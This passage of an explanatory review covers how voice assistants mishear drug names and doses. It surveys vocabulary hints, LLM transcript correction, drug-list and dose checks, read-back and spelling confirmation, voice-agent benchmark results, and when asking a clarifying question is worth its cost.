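Hints work best when a rare name competes with ordinary words. Listing "atorvastatin" should make "a tour of staten" less likely. Hints help much less when two listed names sound alike, because listing both hydroxyzine and hydralazine raises the odds of both. Listing both could even do harm, since a mumbled name that would have been transcribed as "hydraulic scene" may now be transcribed as the wrong drug. If the developer boosts only hydroxyzine, there will be more errors when people say "hydralazine".

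In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) measured how error rates change as the list grows. They extended Whisper in two ways. Method A picks one relevant item from the list at each step, or none. Method B adds each listed item to the decoder's vocabulary as a single unit. They compared both with three audio-language models that received the list in the prompt. The table shows error rates on rare words, such as names and products, in recordings of earnings calls.

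| What the list contained | Whisper, method A | Whisper, method B | VibeVoice-ASR (audio-language model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No list | 18.7% | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| Only the rare words spoken | 11.7% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Those words and 10 others | 11.7% | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| Those words and 250 others | 11.9% | 11.2% | 16.4% |
| 250 others, without the words spoken | 22.0% | 29.0% | 22.6% |

The largest gain in the study, a 93% cut in VibeVoice's errors on rare words in YouTube recordings, came from a list that held only the rare words in each recording, which no real assistant could know. The last row is more worrying, because it shows that when the speaker's word was missing from a list of 250, method B did far worse than with no list. Most of the additional errors were insertions of listed words. A pharmacy assistant with such a list could serve people badly if they ask about a drug too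 new to be on it. The 250 extra words were also chosen at random, so the test doesn't show how often listing one drug makes an assistant transcribe it in place of another that sounds similar.

The usual remedy is to shorten the list for each recording. Huber and Waibel used another model to check whether each listed word occurred in the audio. With 250 extra words, this cut VibeVoice's error rate from 16.4% to 12.1%, but it takes a separate pass for every word on the list. *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrieves likely candidates from 98,000 medical and media terms before recognition. *RLBR* (2026) instead rewards the model during training for recognizing listed words correctly, which reduced errors on them by 28% to 44% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

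*Training-Free Contextual ASR via SpeechLLM-Based Error-Aware Selective Retrieval* (2026) locates doubtful parts of the transcript, then looks up only those in a dictionary of specialist terms. The researchers tested it on medical, financial and air-traffic speech. However, they built the dictionaries from the correct transcripts, whereas a real product's dictionary would have gaps. They also left out number words, so the method doesn't help when "fifteen" is confused with "fifty".

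### Training on synthetic speech

A developer who can retrain the recognizer can teach it the missing words. There are few recordings of people saying rare drug names, so developers generate synthetic speech. In *Synthetic Data Domain Adaptation for ASR* (2026), a language model wrote sentences containing specialist terms, and a speech synthesizer read them in 19 American voices. The researchers trained Whisper on 50 hours of this speech for each subject. They also respelled words phonetically to vary the pronunciation, which matters for medicines because many people mispronounce generic drug names.

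The main risk is that the recognizer becomes better at transcribing synthetic speech than human speech. *Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming* (2026) describes a recognizer for endoscopy, in which doctors examine the gut with a camera. The developers adapted it entirely on synthetic speech, first clean and then noisy. Its character error rate was 3.21% on clean test speech and 3.29% on noisy test speech, but the test speech was also synthetic. The street-name study found gains for real speakers, but mainly on names included in the training, so the recognizer would need more training as new drugs appear.

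### Asking a language model to fix the text

A developer without access to the recognizer can still correct a transcript by sending it to a language model with an instruction to fix recognition errors, then passing on the result. However, the model may also change words that were right.

Kudryavtsev and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own transcripts, either from the text alone or with the audio as well. They counted repairs and new errors separately. From the text alone, the model introduced errors into 13% of the correct transcripts of medical dictation and 32% of those of synthetic Russian speech. With the audio, these figures fell to 2% and 3%, though the instructions for the two conditions also differed. Some of the new errors were trivial, such as splitting a compound word, but in one case the model, working from the text alone, changed a correct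 "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

A corrector like this can do more harm than good even if it fixes many errors. Suppose it improves 25% of faulty transcripts and damages 13% of correct ones, which is close to what Gemini did from text alone on medical dictation. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain an error, it improves 25 and damages 117. It improves more transcripts than it damages only if more than about a third of them were faulty to begin with:

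0.13 / (0.25 + 0.13) = 34%

Text-only correction of drug names can fix an error or make it more dangerous. It changed "forxa" to the right name, Forxiga, a diabetes drug. But it changed "oxyconosol" to "OxyContin", a powerful opioid, when the speaker had said "oxiconazole", which treats fungal skin infections. The second change leaves the word error rate the same, because it replaces one wrong word with another, but it is much more dangerous because "oxyconosol" at least looks wrong. When Gemini also had the audio, it got oxiconazole right but left "forxa" uncorrected.

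A correcting model can also add drugs that the speaker didn't mention. In *AI_LectureNote*, language models inserted "ibuprofen" into a lecture passage about drugs that damage hearing. Binici, Kashyap and colleagues (2024) warned of this risk in *MEDSAGE*. They left the transcripts uncorrected and instead trained the model that summarises them on simulated errors, such as "shook tie-and-all" for "took a Tylenol". Its performance on faulty transcripts improved by up to 16%.

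### Medical speech from Nigeria, the UK and the US

*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test on medical conversations, using 191 mock consultations: 25 from Nigeria, 57 from the UK and 109 from the US. Six recognizers transcribed them, and three language models corrected the transcripts from text alone. The table shows error rates before and after correction by Gemini 1.5 Pro. A medical term counts as one unit even if it has several words.

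| Recordings and recognizer | All words: before | After | Medical terms: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria, Azure | 27.4% | 23.9% | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| Nigeria, Canary | 24.2% | 21.0% | 30.2% | 25.8% |
| Nigeria, Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.2% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Nigeria, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% | 12.9% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| UK, Azure | 18.4% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
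| UK, Canary | 20.7% | 15.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| UK, Amazon Transcribe Medical | 10.0% | 12.1% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| UK, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.3% | 10.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |

Correction helped the two weakest recognizers and hurt the two strongest, as expected from the calculation above. The pattern was the same in the US recordings, where Azure's word error rate fell from 14.2% to 8.5% and Gemini's rose from 6.2% to 9.8%.

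The results for medical terms are less encouraging. On the UK recordings, correction removed about a third of Azure's word errors but almost none of its errors in medical terms. The clearest improvement in medical terms was for Canary on Nigerian speech, where about one term in four was still wrong.

The language model was better at fixing errors when the wrong word was close to the right one. It resolved about two-thirds of the medical errors that involved fewer than five characters, such as "fexifenadine" for the allergy drug fexofenadine. It struggled when the recognizer had confused metformin, a diabetes drug, with warfarin, a blood thinner. In Canary's transcripts, correction removed 44 medication substitutions but added 12 medications that nobody had mentioned. The effect on the risk of harm depends on which drugs were involved, and Adedeji and colleagues did not rate the errors by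 harm. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may recognize more drug names, but a model that works only from text still can't determine which of two real drugs the speaker named.

### Checks before and after a correction

Some bad corrections are easy to block. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* also reports results from having GPT-4 correct 1,441 transcripts of speech from people with speech impairments. The corrections lowered the word error rate from 31.1% to 24.3% for a wav2vec recognizer trained on such speech, but raised it from 34.7% to 41.0% for Whisper. Good corrections were usually small, while bad ones were often long stretches of invented text with little connection to the transcript. When someone asked to open Duolingo, the recognizer wrote "open gulamnba", and GPT-4 returned that phrase followed by "corrected text open gym NBA".

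Whisper's error rate would have been 29.3% if the developer could have discarded every correction that made the transcript worse. A program can't identify those corrections without the correct text, but it can reject any correction that is much longer than the original. That would stop the Duolingo example but not a swap of one drug name for another.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, built a more thorough set of checks with three stages:

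1. The language model decides whether the transcript contains an error. If it finds none, the transcript stays as it is.
2. The model locates the wrong word, writes out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and picks one. If it isn't confident in the result, it tries again.
3. The model checks that the answer has the right format and that it completed every step. If not, the system keeps the original transcript.

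In tests with DeepSeek-V2 on Mandarin speech, the uncorrected transcripts had a character error rate of 5.1%. Simply asking the model to correct them raised the rate to 53.1%, mostly because it added text by answering questions or continuing sentences instead of correcting them. Adding the first check lowered the rate to 8.2%, and the complete method lowered it to 4.7%.

So the checks mainly prevented damage by the language model, and the net gain over no correction was only 0.4 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the gain reached 1.1 points. The complete method with DeepSeek fixed 383 faulty sentences and broke 98 correct ones, about one for every four fixed. It also used more than three times as much text processing as the plain request, which would delay replies in a spoken conversation. The final check tests whether the model followed the procedure, so a well-argued change to the wrong drug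 would pass.

### Several candidates, context and the sound

Another way to limit invention is to have the language model choose only from the recognizer's N-best list. If "hydroxyzine" is third on the list, the model can recover it. The model can't introduce a drug that isn't on the list, even when that drug is the one the user named.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) compared choosing from a list of candidate transcripts with free rewriting on Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. With one Qwen model, choosing from five candidates gave a word error rate of 14.7%, while free rewriting from the same five gave 14.4%, or 13.8% when the prompt included three examples of corrections. For a medical assistant, this small gain may not be worth the risk that rewriting adds a drug name that was in none of the candidates.

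Context, such as an earlier mention of itching, can help decide between candidates. *MedSpeak* (Song, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a medical knowledge graph, a database of how medical terms are related and how they sound. The paper reports better recognition of medical terms and more correct answers to spoken medical questions.

Poncelet and Van hamme (2026), in *Towards Deep Contextual Reasoning from Broad Descriptions for ASR with Speech-LLM*, trained an audio-language model to correct its own transcript using a broad description of the video that the speech came from, with the recording still available. The model first writes a transcript, then reads the description, explains which words the topic makes doubtful and writes a corrected version. In one training example, "jingling" is corrected to "Jinling", an old name for Nanjing, because the talk is about a Chinese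 temple.

In the best version, the error rate on rare words in academic talks fell from 24.6% to 23.1%. The model made corrections in 29% of the recordings. Of these, 32% reduced the number of errors, 52% made no difference and 17% increased it. When a text-only model of the same family corrected the same transcripts, the overall word error rate rose from 9.6% to 14.3%. Giving that model the description as well raised the rate to 19.8%, presumably because it had more material to add and no audio to check it against.

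### Drug lists and dose ranges

A program can also check the transcript against facts from outside the conversation, most simply by checking whether the drug exists. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on names from RxNorm, a US database of medicines, and on misspellings they generated by adding, dropping or swapping letters. They tested the detectors on 1,922 names from nursing-home records that were not in the training data. One detector found 78% of the misspelled names, and 63% of the names it flagged were in fact misspelled. An ordinary dictionary check found nearly all the misspelled names, but more than half of its flags were false alarms.

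The names that every method got wrong were almost all correctly spelled, and most were brand names, such as Veozah, a treatment for hot flushes. New brand names look like mistakes to a program that has never encountered them. The misspellings used for training also imitated typing errors rather than mishearings, so the methods could perform worse on transcripts.

A spelling detector could flag "oxyconosol", and the assistant could then look for the right name instead of guessing "OxyContin". But the detector checks each name without the rest of the sentence. "Hydralazine" is a correctly spelled drug name, so it passes even when the user said a different drug, as does "warfarin" in place of "metformin". As recognizers get better at producing real words, this check will catch fewer errors.

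Dose range checks have a similar limitation. Among the errors in the surgical case reports, a range check would catch the 300-fold fentanyl dose but miss the change from 300 mg of aspirin to 75 mg. For the hydroxyzine question, a check against tablet strengths would flag "fifteen milligrams", which the person said, and accept the incorrect "fifty", which is a standard tablet.

A program should never replace an unusual dose with a usual one. Someone who says they have taken fifty tablets may be reporting an overdose, and changing "fifty" to "five" would hide the emergency.

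### The user's own prescriptions and holdings

A system can use personal records to favour one real name over another, which it can't do with a general drug list. Apple's researchers reduced errors in names by 73.6% on a voice-assistant task by retrieving similar-sounding names from personal databases, according to *KeyASRBench* (2026).

Suppose the sound favours hydralazine over hydroxyzine by 0.6 to 0.4. The user's record lists hydroxyzine, so before the user speaks, the assistant considers hydroxyzine more likely by 0.9 to 0.1. Multiplying the two figures for each drug gives:

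- hydroxyzine: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- hydralazine: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The probability of hydroxyzine is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 86%, so using the record reverses the recognizer's choice. This calculation assumes that 0.6 and 0.4 reflect only the sound. Most neural recognizers' scores also reflect how common each word is, so multiplying them by probabilities from the record would partly count word frequency twice.

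Now suppose a doctor prescribed hydralazine this morning and the record hasn't been updated. The user says "hydralazine", and the sound favours it by the same 0.6 to 0.4. The assistant does the same calculation, gets 86% for hydroxyzine and replaces a correct word with a wrong one. Clearer speech may not help, because even if the sound favoured hydralazine by 0.85 to 0.15, hydroxyzine would still be more likely, at 61%. The sound has to favour hydralazine by more than 0.9 to 0.1 before the assistant leaves "hydralazine" in the transcript.

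The 0.9 is the wrong figure to use because it describes what the user takes, not what the user is likely to ask about. People have good reason to ask about medicines that are new to them, or that belong to a child or a parent. "Can I take this with my other tablets?" is a natural question about a drug that isn't on the list yet. If the developer finds that 40% of such questions concern the unlisted drug of the pair, the figures become 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.4. Each drug then has a probability of 50%, so the assistant can't use the record to determine which one the user meant.

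Investment records are much more useful for correcting sell requests than buy requests, because people normally sell what they own. If the assistant can't tell whether a customer asked to sell "V" or "B", and the customer owns Visa but not Barrick Mining, the customer very likely said "V". Similarly, a customer with 20 shares probably didn't ask to sell 50, but could easily want to buy 50.

Even with an up-to-date record, 86% accuracy means the assistant picks the wrong drug about one time in seven, which is too often to change the transcript without asking. A safer design keeps both names when the audio and the record point to different drugs, and gives no advice about either until the user confirms which one they meant.

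## Asking, spelling and reading back

If the audio suggests hydralazine but the user's record suggests hydroxyzine, the assistant can resolve the conflict by asking the user. It can ask in several ways, some of which require more work from the user than others.

| Method | Example | What the user has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit confirmation | "Did you say hydroxyzine?" | Answer yes or no |
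| Implicit confirmation | "And how often do you take the hydroxyzine?" | Interrupt if the name is wrong |
| Spelling request | "Could you spell the name of the medicine?" | Say each letter |
| Targeted repetition | "What did you say after 'fifteen milligrams of'?" | Repeat a few words |

Implicit confirmation, in which the assistant includes the name in its next question, is the quickest method if the name is right, because the conversation carries on. If the name is wrong, the user has to notice and object, and users often don't. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, analysed 449 sessions with RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. Users left a wrong value uncorrected 10% of the time when RoomLine asked about it explicitly ("Did you say 10 a.m.?"), and 52% of the time when it included the value in its next question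 ("starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?").

Users sometimes had good reason not to correct an error. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that someone wanted a whiteboard, the person could ignore it and still book the right room. Users later corrected 49 of the 118 errors they had let pass, and 47 of those 49 affected whether they got the booking they wanted. They never corrected another 14 errors that also affected this.

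In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) found an even higher rate: users of a Swedish system that gave walking directions failed to correct 82% of its wrong implicit confirmations. It confirmed with very short phrases, such as "a red building", and users often didn't realise it was checking its understanding. Both systems are almost twenty years old, and people may respond differently to today's more natural voices.

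An assistant's answer can also act as an implicit confirmation, even if the developer didn't plan it. A reply that begins "Hydralazine can lower your blood pressure" gives the user a chance to object to the drug's name. Bohus counted these unplanned confirmations separately and found that users often let errors in them pass too, so developers can't assume that users will catch a wrong drug name just because the answer contains it.

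Explicit questions can fail too, because the recognizer can mishear the reply. When RoomLine asked users to confirm a value it had heard correctly, 94% of their replies contained a "yes" or something similar, but only 87% of the recognizer's transcripts did. It transcribed one reply, "yes until noon", as "guest until one". When the value was wrong, 27% of replies contained neither a yes nor a no, usually because the user repeated the right value. If the assistant asks "Did you say hydralazine?" and the user replies "hydroxyzine", the program has to treat that as a correction.

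### Read-back in medicine and aviation

Nurses and pharmacists have the same problem when a doctor gives an order by telephone. The *Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory* describes a nurse who heard an order for clonidine 0.1 mg, which lowers blood pressure, as "Klonopin 0.1 mg", a drug for seizures and panic attacks. The advisory notes that only the prescriber can verify that the other person heard the order correctly.

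The standard protection is a read-back. In the United States, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention advises whoever takes a spoken order to write it down, read it back and get confirmation. Its *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions* also advises staff to confirm the drug's name by spelling it, giving both its brand and generic names, or stating what it is for. They should say a dose of 50 mg as "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams", so that nobody mistakes it for fifteen. Canadian advice summarised by Patient Safety Solutions is similar, and suggests a phonetic alphabet for letters that sound alike ("m" as in Mary).

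These rules suggest that the assistant should confirm a drug's use along with its name. If a user takes an antihistamine for itching, "Did you say hydralazine?" gives them only a name that sounds much like the right one. "Hydralazine, the blood pressure medicine?" also gives them a use that will seem wrong. To confirm the dose, the assistant could say "fifteen, one five".

In aviation, pilots read instructions back to the controller. A notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, told controllers to make sure a pilot's read-back is correct and to fix it if it is wrong or incomplete. Under the current order, the FAA's *JO 7110.65BB* (2026), a controller who tells a pilot to stop short of a runway must request a read-back if the pilot doesn't give one. The article *Read-back or Hear-back* says "Roger" is never an acceptable substitute for reading back a clearance. An assistant that replies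 "Got it" has the same fault, since the user can't tell what it heard.

Read-back works in these settings partly because both people are trained and know what to listen for. Someone who is ill, or who has only seen their medicine's name on a label, will catch errors less reliably. Even for trained staff, NCC MERP recommends limiting spoken orders to urgent situations, and it rules them out for cancer chemotherapy.

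### How well current voice systems collect exact values

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests whether voice systems can use these methods well. In each of 200 tasks, the system speaks to a caller to fill in a value missing from a database, and submits it once. The value must match the correct one exactly to count. The caller is a language model with a synthetic voice that gives a value only when asked, spells accurately on request and corrects wrong read-backs.

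Each system did every task in three sound conditions. One was an ordinary call, another had background noise, muffling and gaps in the audio, and the third had interruptions, restarts and short interjections such as "mm-hm". The main score is the share of tasks in which the system got the value right in all three conditions. The default instructions required the system to record the value exactly and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but let it decide when and how to check.

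A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the tasks themselves are easy. Of the voice systems, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live passed 14% in all three conditions, GPT-Realtime-2 passed 15% or 20% depending on how much reasoning it did, and Grok Voice passed 41%. Success varied greatly with the type of value.

| Type of value | Correct in all three conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
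| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes, such as vehicle identification numbers | 25% |
| Properties (invented) | 18% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Coined names (invented) | 3% |
| Medications | 2% |

Each figure comes from 60 system-task pairs, so 2% for medications is one success. Ray and Barres deliberately chose hard values for half of each category and required a system to succeed three times, so accuracy in one ordinary call would be higher. Still, the result is very poor given that the caller would patiently spell anything.

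Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format, which rules out most mistakes. The medication names came from the RxNorm database, but the systems had no access to it. A product could give its speech recognizer that list of names, although the tests of vocabulary hints showed that long lists also cause errors.

One successful call is weak evidence that a system can do a task reliably. Ray and Barres gave GPT-Realtime-2 a stricter set of instructions and tested it three times under ordinary conditions. Its pass rates were similar (75%, 76% and 77%), but it passed only 52% of tasks in all three runs. When two of the ordinary runs were replaced with runs that had noise and interruptions, it passed 39% of tasks in all three.

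### Noticing an error and repairing it

The systems often got a value wrong on the first attempt. Ray and Barres recorded which first attempts each system checked with the caller and which value it finally submitted, so that they could separate detecting an error from correcting it.

| System | First attempt wrong | Wrong values checked | Correct values checked | Checked errors that ended correct |
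| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (most reasoning) | 69% | 66% | 50% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65% | 64% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok Voice | 42% | 94% | 96% | 24% |

GPT and Gemini checked wrong values only slightly more often than right ones, so they had only a limited ability to detect likely errors. Grok checked almost every value, so it didn't need this ability.

More checking did not lead to many more repairs. GPT checked and repaired 18% of its errors, Gemini 24% and Grok 23% (the share of errors checked multiplied by the share of those that were repaired). Grok's better overall results seem to come mainly from getting more values right on the first attempt. The systems often kept the wrong value after the caller corrected it, or made up a new one.

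Combining read-back and spelling may correct more errors than using either alone. Of 347 wrong first attempts, the systems eventually corrected 10% without any check, 26% with a read-back alone, 24% with spelling alone and 35% with both. The systems chose when to use each method, so some of the difference could come from which values they chose to spell.

Reviewers also examined 90 failed calls and blamed the voice system for 81. They agreed that 42 of these were transcription errors and 16 were errors of logic. They couldn't agree on the type for most of the rest. Better speech recognition would therefore help a lot, but a system also has to use the caller's correction properly after hearing it.

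### What a fixed procedure adds

In a second set of calls, the instructions required the system to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct any error, get confirmation and only then submit it. The share of tasks passed in all three conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, to between 37% and 54%. Calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

For a medicines assistant, that seems a good trade-off. The procedure is also easy to add because it only requires changing the prompt. More reasoning is less dependable. It raised GPT-Realtime-2's score from 15% to 20% when the model chose its own method, but lowered it from 46% to 39% when the model followed the procedure.

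Even so, the best system failed on nearly half of the tasks in at least one condition. Real calls may go worse, because the simulated caller received the system's words as text and couldn't mishear a read-back. The researchers found clear faults, such as mispronounced or missing words, in 2% to 4% of the systems' spoken sentences. A real user who asked about hydroxyzine might mishear a slurred "hydralazine" as "hydroxyzine" and confirm the wrong drug.

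The callers had some difficult habits, such as correcting themselves halfway through spelling a name or saying "zed" for Z. None of these clearly changed the success rate, but some made calls longer. When the caller mispronounced the value, the share of calls with a spelling request rose by 24 percentage points and the average call took 26 seconds longer. The lack of a clear effect on success is encouraging for drug names, which many people mispronounce, if users will put up with the delay.

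### Several values in one call

Errors compound when a request contains several critical values, as they did in VoiceCodeBench. If a system gets each value right 77% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets two right 59% (0.77²) and three right 46% (0.77³) of the time.

Ray and Barres found that 53% of calls with three values succeeded, with 75% of the individual values correct. Independent errors would have given a success rate of 42% (0.75³), so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the calls. This raises the overall success rate, but people in the affected calls may get several values wrong at once.

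Checking each value before moving to the next, and trying again after an error, raised the success rate for calls with several values from 64% to 82%. The test doesn't separate the effect of checking from that of retrying. A real system also needs something to check each value against, such as the pharmacy's records for a prescription number. No record will show whether a user meant to ask about a drug they have never taken.

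Confirming every value separately makes a conversation tedious. Nuance, a speech technology company, warns in its design guide *Requesting confirmation* that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction, and suggests confirming related items together. For example, an assistant can confirm a drug and its dose in one question: "Fifteen, one five, milligrams of hydroxyzine, for itching. Is that right?" Confirming a long list of values at once is riskier, because a user may say yes after listening properly to only some of them.

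### Repeating only what clearer sound would fix

Repeating a word helps if noise covered it, but probably not if the recognizer doesn't know the word or if it sounds identical to another. PARDON, a system by Parashar and colleagues, tries to tell these cases apart. (It has no connection with *Pardon?*, the test with masked answers described earlier.)

The training data are conversations recorded both by a distant microphone and by one close to each speaker. The same recognizer transcribes both recordings. Where the transcripts differ, the distant recording probably caused an error that clearer sound would fix. A mistake that appears in both transcripts is not labeled as an error, because asking for a repetition would be pointless. A small network learns from these examples to estimate, for each word, how many errors a repetition would correct. The estimate can exceed one, because the recognizer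 may have dropped several words at that point.

PARDON then weighs this benefit against the speaker's effort, with a penalty for each interruption and each repeated word. Suppose the penalty is 1 error for an interruption and 0.5 for each repeated word. If repeating three neighbouring words would fix 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 errors, the total benefit is 2.9. Subtracting 1.5 for the three words leaves 1.4, which is more than the interruption penalty of 1, so PARDON interrupts. Repeating the middle word alone would leave only 0.7, so PARDON would not interrupt.

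The question quotes the words on either side of the doubtful part. In one meeting, the recognizer transcribed "We have the number buttons, I guess", and PARDON generated the question "What did you say before 'the number'?" The answer was "leave out", which reversed the meaning of the sentence. A language model then replaced only the doubtful words, so it could not introduce errors elsewhere.

PARDON reduced word error rate by up to 24% relative to the original transcripts. In the recordings of meetings, where the original rate was 30%, a 24% reduction would bring it to about 23%. Having a language model correct the transcripts without asking anyone reduced the rate by only 6%. Software that removes background noise raised the rate to 32.4%.

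The quality of the simulated replies made a large difference. The 23% reduction in meetings came from replies in a clear synthetic voice. The 16% reduction came from the speaker's own words on the close microphone, which also picked up hesitations and other people's voices. Some repairs failed because the recognizer misheard the reply too. Others failed because the language model misused a correct reply, and one unnecessary question led the model to delete a word the speaker had said.

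PARDON is designed to ignore unfamiliar drug names if a clearer recording doesn't help, so it would be a poor way to protect against errors in them. The assistant should instead ask the user to spell the name or say what the medicine is for. PARDON also treats every word as equally important, so a medicines assistant would need to give a drug name or a "not" more weight than a filler word.

### When a question is worth its cost

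A developer can extend the same reasoning to the harm an error would do. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant has a value wrong, *r* the chance that asking will fix the error, *L* the loss if the error remains, and *c* the cost of asking. If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it does ask, the user pays *c* and some errors survive, so the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Asking is better when:

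p × r × L > c

The table applies this rule to a music request and a question about a dose. All the figures are invented, except that *r* for the dose is close to the repair rates in τ-Elicitation. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, a five-second question costs $0.03 and a 25-second procedure costs $0.14. Playing the wrong song wastes 20 seconds. A wrong dose does $500 of harm on average, because most such errors do little damage but a few are very serious.

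| | Music request | Dose question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error (*p*) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that asking fixes it (*r*) | 80% | 30% |
| Loss from an error (*L*) | $0.11 | $500 |
| Expected benefit of asking (*p* × *r* × *L*) | $0.01 | $3.00 |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | $0.03 | $0.14 |
| Ask? | No | Yes |

The assistant should ask about the dose and play the song, even though it is five times as likely to have misheard the song. It should ask about the song only if the chance of an error is above about 31%, but about the dose if the chance is above about 0.1%. Few recognizers are accurate enough on doses to stay below that threshold, so in practice the assistant should confirm every dose that affects its advice, whatever the confidence score.

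Skantze worked out a more detailed version of this rule in 2007, comparing actions by how many extra syllables the user and the system had to say. The system could accept what the recognizer wrote, mention it in passing, ask about it, or discard it. Mishearing the user's destination added about 262 syllables. With Skantze's figures for someone who wants to go to a cash machine, the system should accept the destination only if the chance of an error is below about 3.5%. Above about 53%, it should discard the destination and start again. In between, it should ask. But if someone mentions passing a two-storey building, mishearing "two" adds so few syllables that the system should never ask about it. Extra syllables are a reasonable measure of a mistake's harm for walking directions but not for medicines, where most of the harm comes after the conversation.

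The rule can also help a developer choose between methods. In τ-Elicitation, 35% of errors were corrected after both spelling and a read-back, compared with 26% after a read-back alone. If spelling caused that difference, adding it to the dose question would be worth 0.02 × 0.09 × $500 = $0.90, while ten extra seconds would cost the user about $0.06.

The simple formula leaves out cases where a question turns a right value into a wrong one. The user might say yes to a different drug, or the recognizer might mishear the spelling. If this happens to a share *s* of correct values, the developer should subtract (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* from the benefit. For the dose question, an *s* of 0.6% would cancel almost all of the $3.00. Ray and Barres don't report how often checking spoiled a correct value, which would be very useful to know.

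A question can also be well worth asking even if it leaves most of the risk. With *r* at 30%, the chance of a wrong dose falls only from 2% to 1.4%, and the expected loss from the remaining errors is $7.00. The assistant could reduce that loss further by showing the drug and dose on a screen, having the user photograph the label, or passing the question to a pharmacist.

In an emergency, *c* includes the medical harm caused by delay, so the assistant should keep its questions short and limit them to values such as the street address. NCC MERP similarly allows hospital staff in an emergency to repeat an order aloud without first writing it down, but they still have to get it confirmed.

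### When the words are right and the advice is wrong

A read-back can show that the assistant heard the question correctly, but users may wrongly take it as evidence that the answer is correct too. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested this with 32 native English speakers. Each participant read four questions about medicines to four simulated assistants, which a researcher controlled. Every answer was harmful in the circumstances described.

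Before answering, the assistant restated the question either correctly or in a garbled form based on real mistakes by Siri. One question was whether ginseng is safe for someone taking Coumadin, a blood thinner. The garbled version included "Cumberland" and "traditional Chinese Jensen". In both versions, the assistant described ginseng as a common supplement and did not warn about the blood thinner.

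Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases (52%) after a correct paraphrase and in 21 of 64 (33%) after a garbled one. In interviews, several said that a correct paraphrase had made them trust the answer. One thought it meant that the assistant had understood the whole question and could therefore say that the product was safe.

The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Bickmore and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, but their test statistic (χ² = 3.1) would give about 0.08 in an ordinary two-sided test. Because every assistant gave some kind of paraphrase, the study can't show whether a correct one raised trust or a garbled one lowered it. Participants also read prepared questions about imaginary problems, and might be more careful with their own health.

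Worryingly, participants accepted the assistant's advice a third of the time even when its paraphrase had turned the question into near nonsense. A plausible substitution would presumably be harder to notice than "Chinese Jensen", but the study didn't test one.

So a developer who adds read-backs will probably reduce the harm from misheard questions but could increase the harm from wrong answers to questions the assistant heard correctly. Suppose users follow 40% of wrong answers without a read-back and 50% after a correct read-back. If 3% of answers to correctly heard questions are wrong, the read-back leads three more people in 1,000 to follow bad advice. To be worthwhile, it has to prevent more harm than that by catching recognition errors. Developers therefore have good reason to measure the accuracy of the advice separately, using typed questions or perfect transcripts, before adding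 features that make people trust it more.

The wording can help too. "I heard fifteen milligrams of hydroxyzine. Is that right?" makes it clear that the assistant is checking what it heard, while "I understand your situation" implies much more understanding without checking anything. In the experiment, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases with a warning that the information was no alternative to a doctor's advice, and in 4 of 64 cases without it. Some participants said they would soon ignore a warning that came with every answer, so it is best to keep it for advice that someone might act on.

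Bickmore and colleagues also suggest checking what the user has understood and intends to do. After answering the hydroxyzine question, the assistant could ask, "So what are you going to take tonight?" If the user replies "fifty milligrams", the assistant has another chance to notice that one of them misheard the other. The extra question takes time, and the recognizer may also get the reply wrong, so it makes most sense when the possible harm is large.

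### Who has to answer the extra questions

An assistant that asks only when it detects a possible error will ask some people more often than others. In the study of San Francisco street names, recognizers made one and a half times as many errors for people whose primary language wasn't English as for people who spoke only English. Even with perfect error detection, an assistant would therefore question the first group one and a half times as often. Parashar and colleagues warn that PARDON could interrupt speakers with under-represented accents more often, though they didn't measure this.

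The extra questions may also help these users less, just as they helped the simulated user with an Indian accent less in the study by Peng and colleagues. In the rule, *p* is higher for such a speaker but *r* is lower, so they answer more questions and benefit less from each one. Spelling may be especially hard for someone with aphasia, or for someone who learned letter names in another language.

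Asking less isn't a fair solution either, because the same people would then get more wrong answers that nobody has checked. Something close to this happened in τ-Elicitation, where callers had one of five synthetic voices. The gap in success between a system's best and worst voice was 15 to 28 percentage points, and no system checked more often with the voice it recognized worst. The test shows that current systems don't reliably become more careful with a speaker they have trouble understanding, but five voices are too few to show which groups of people would be affected.

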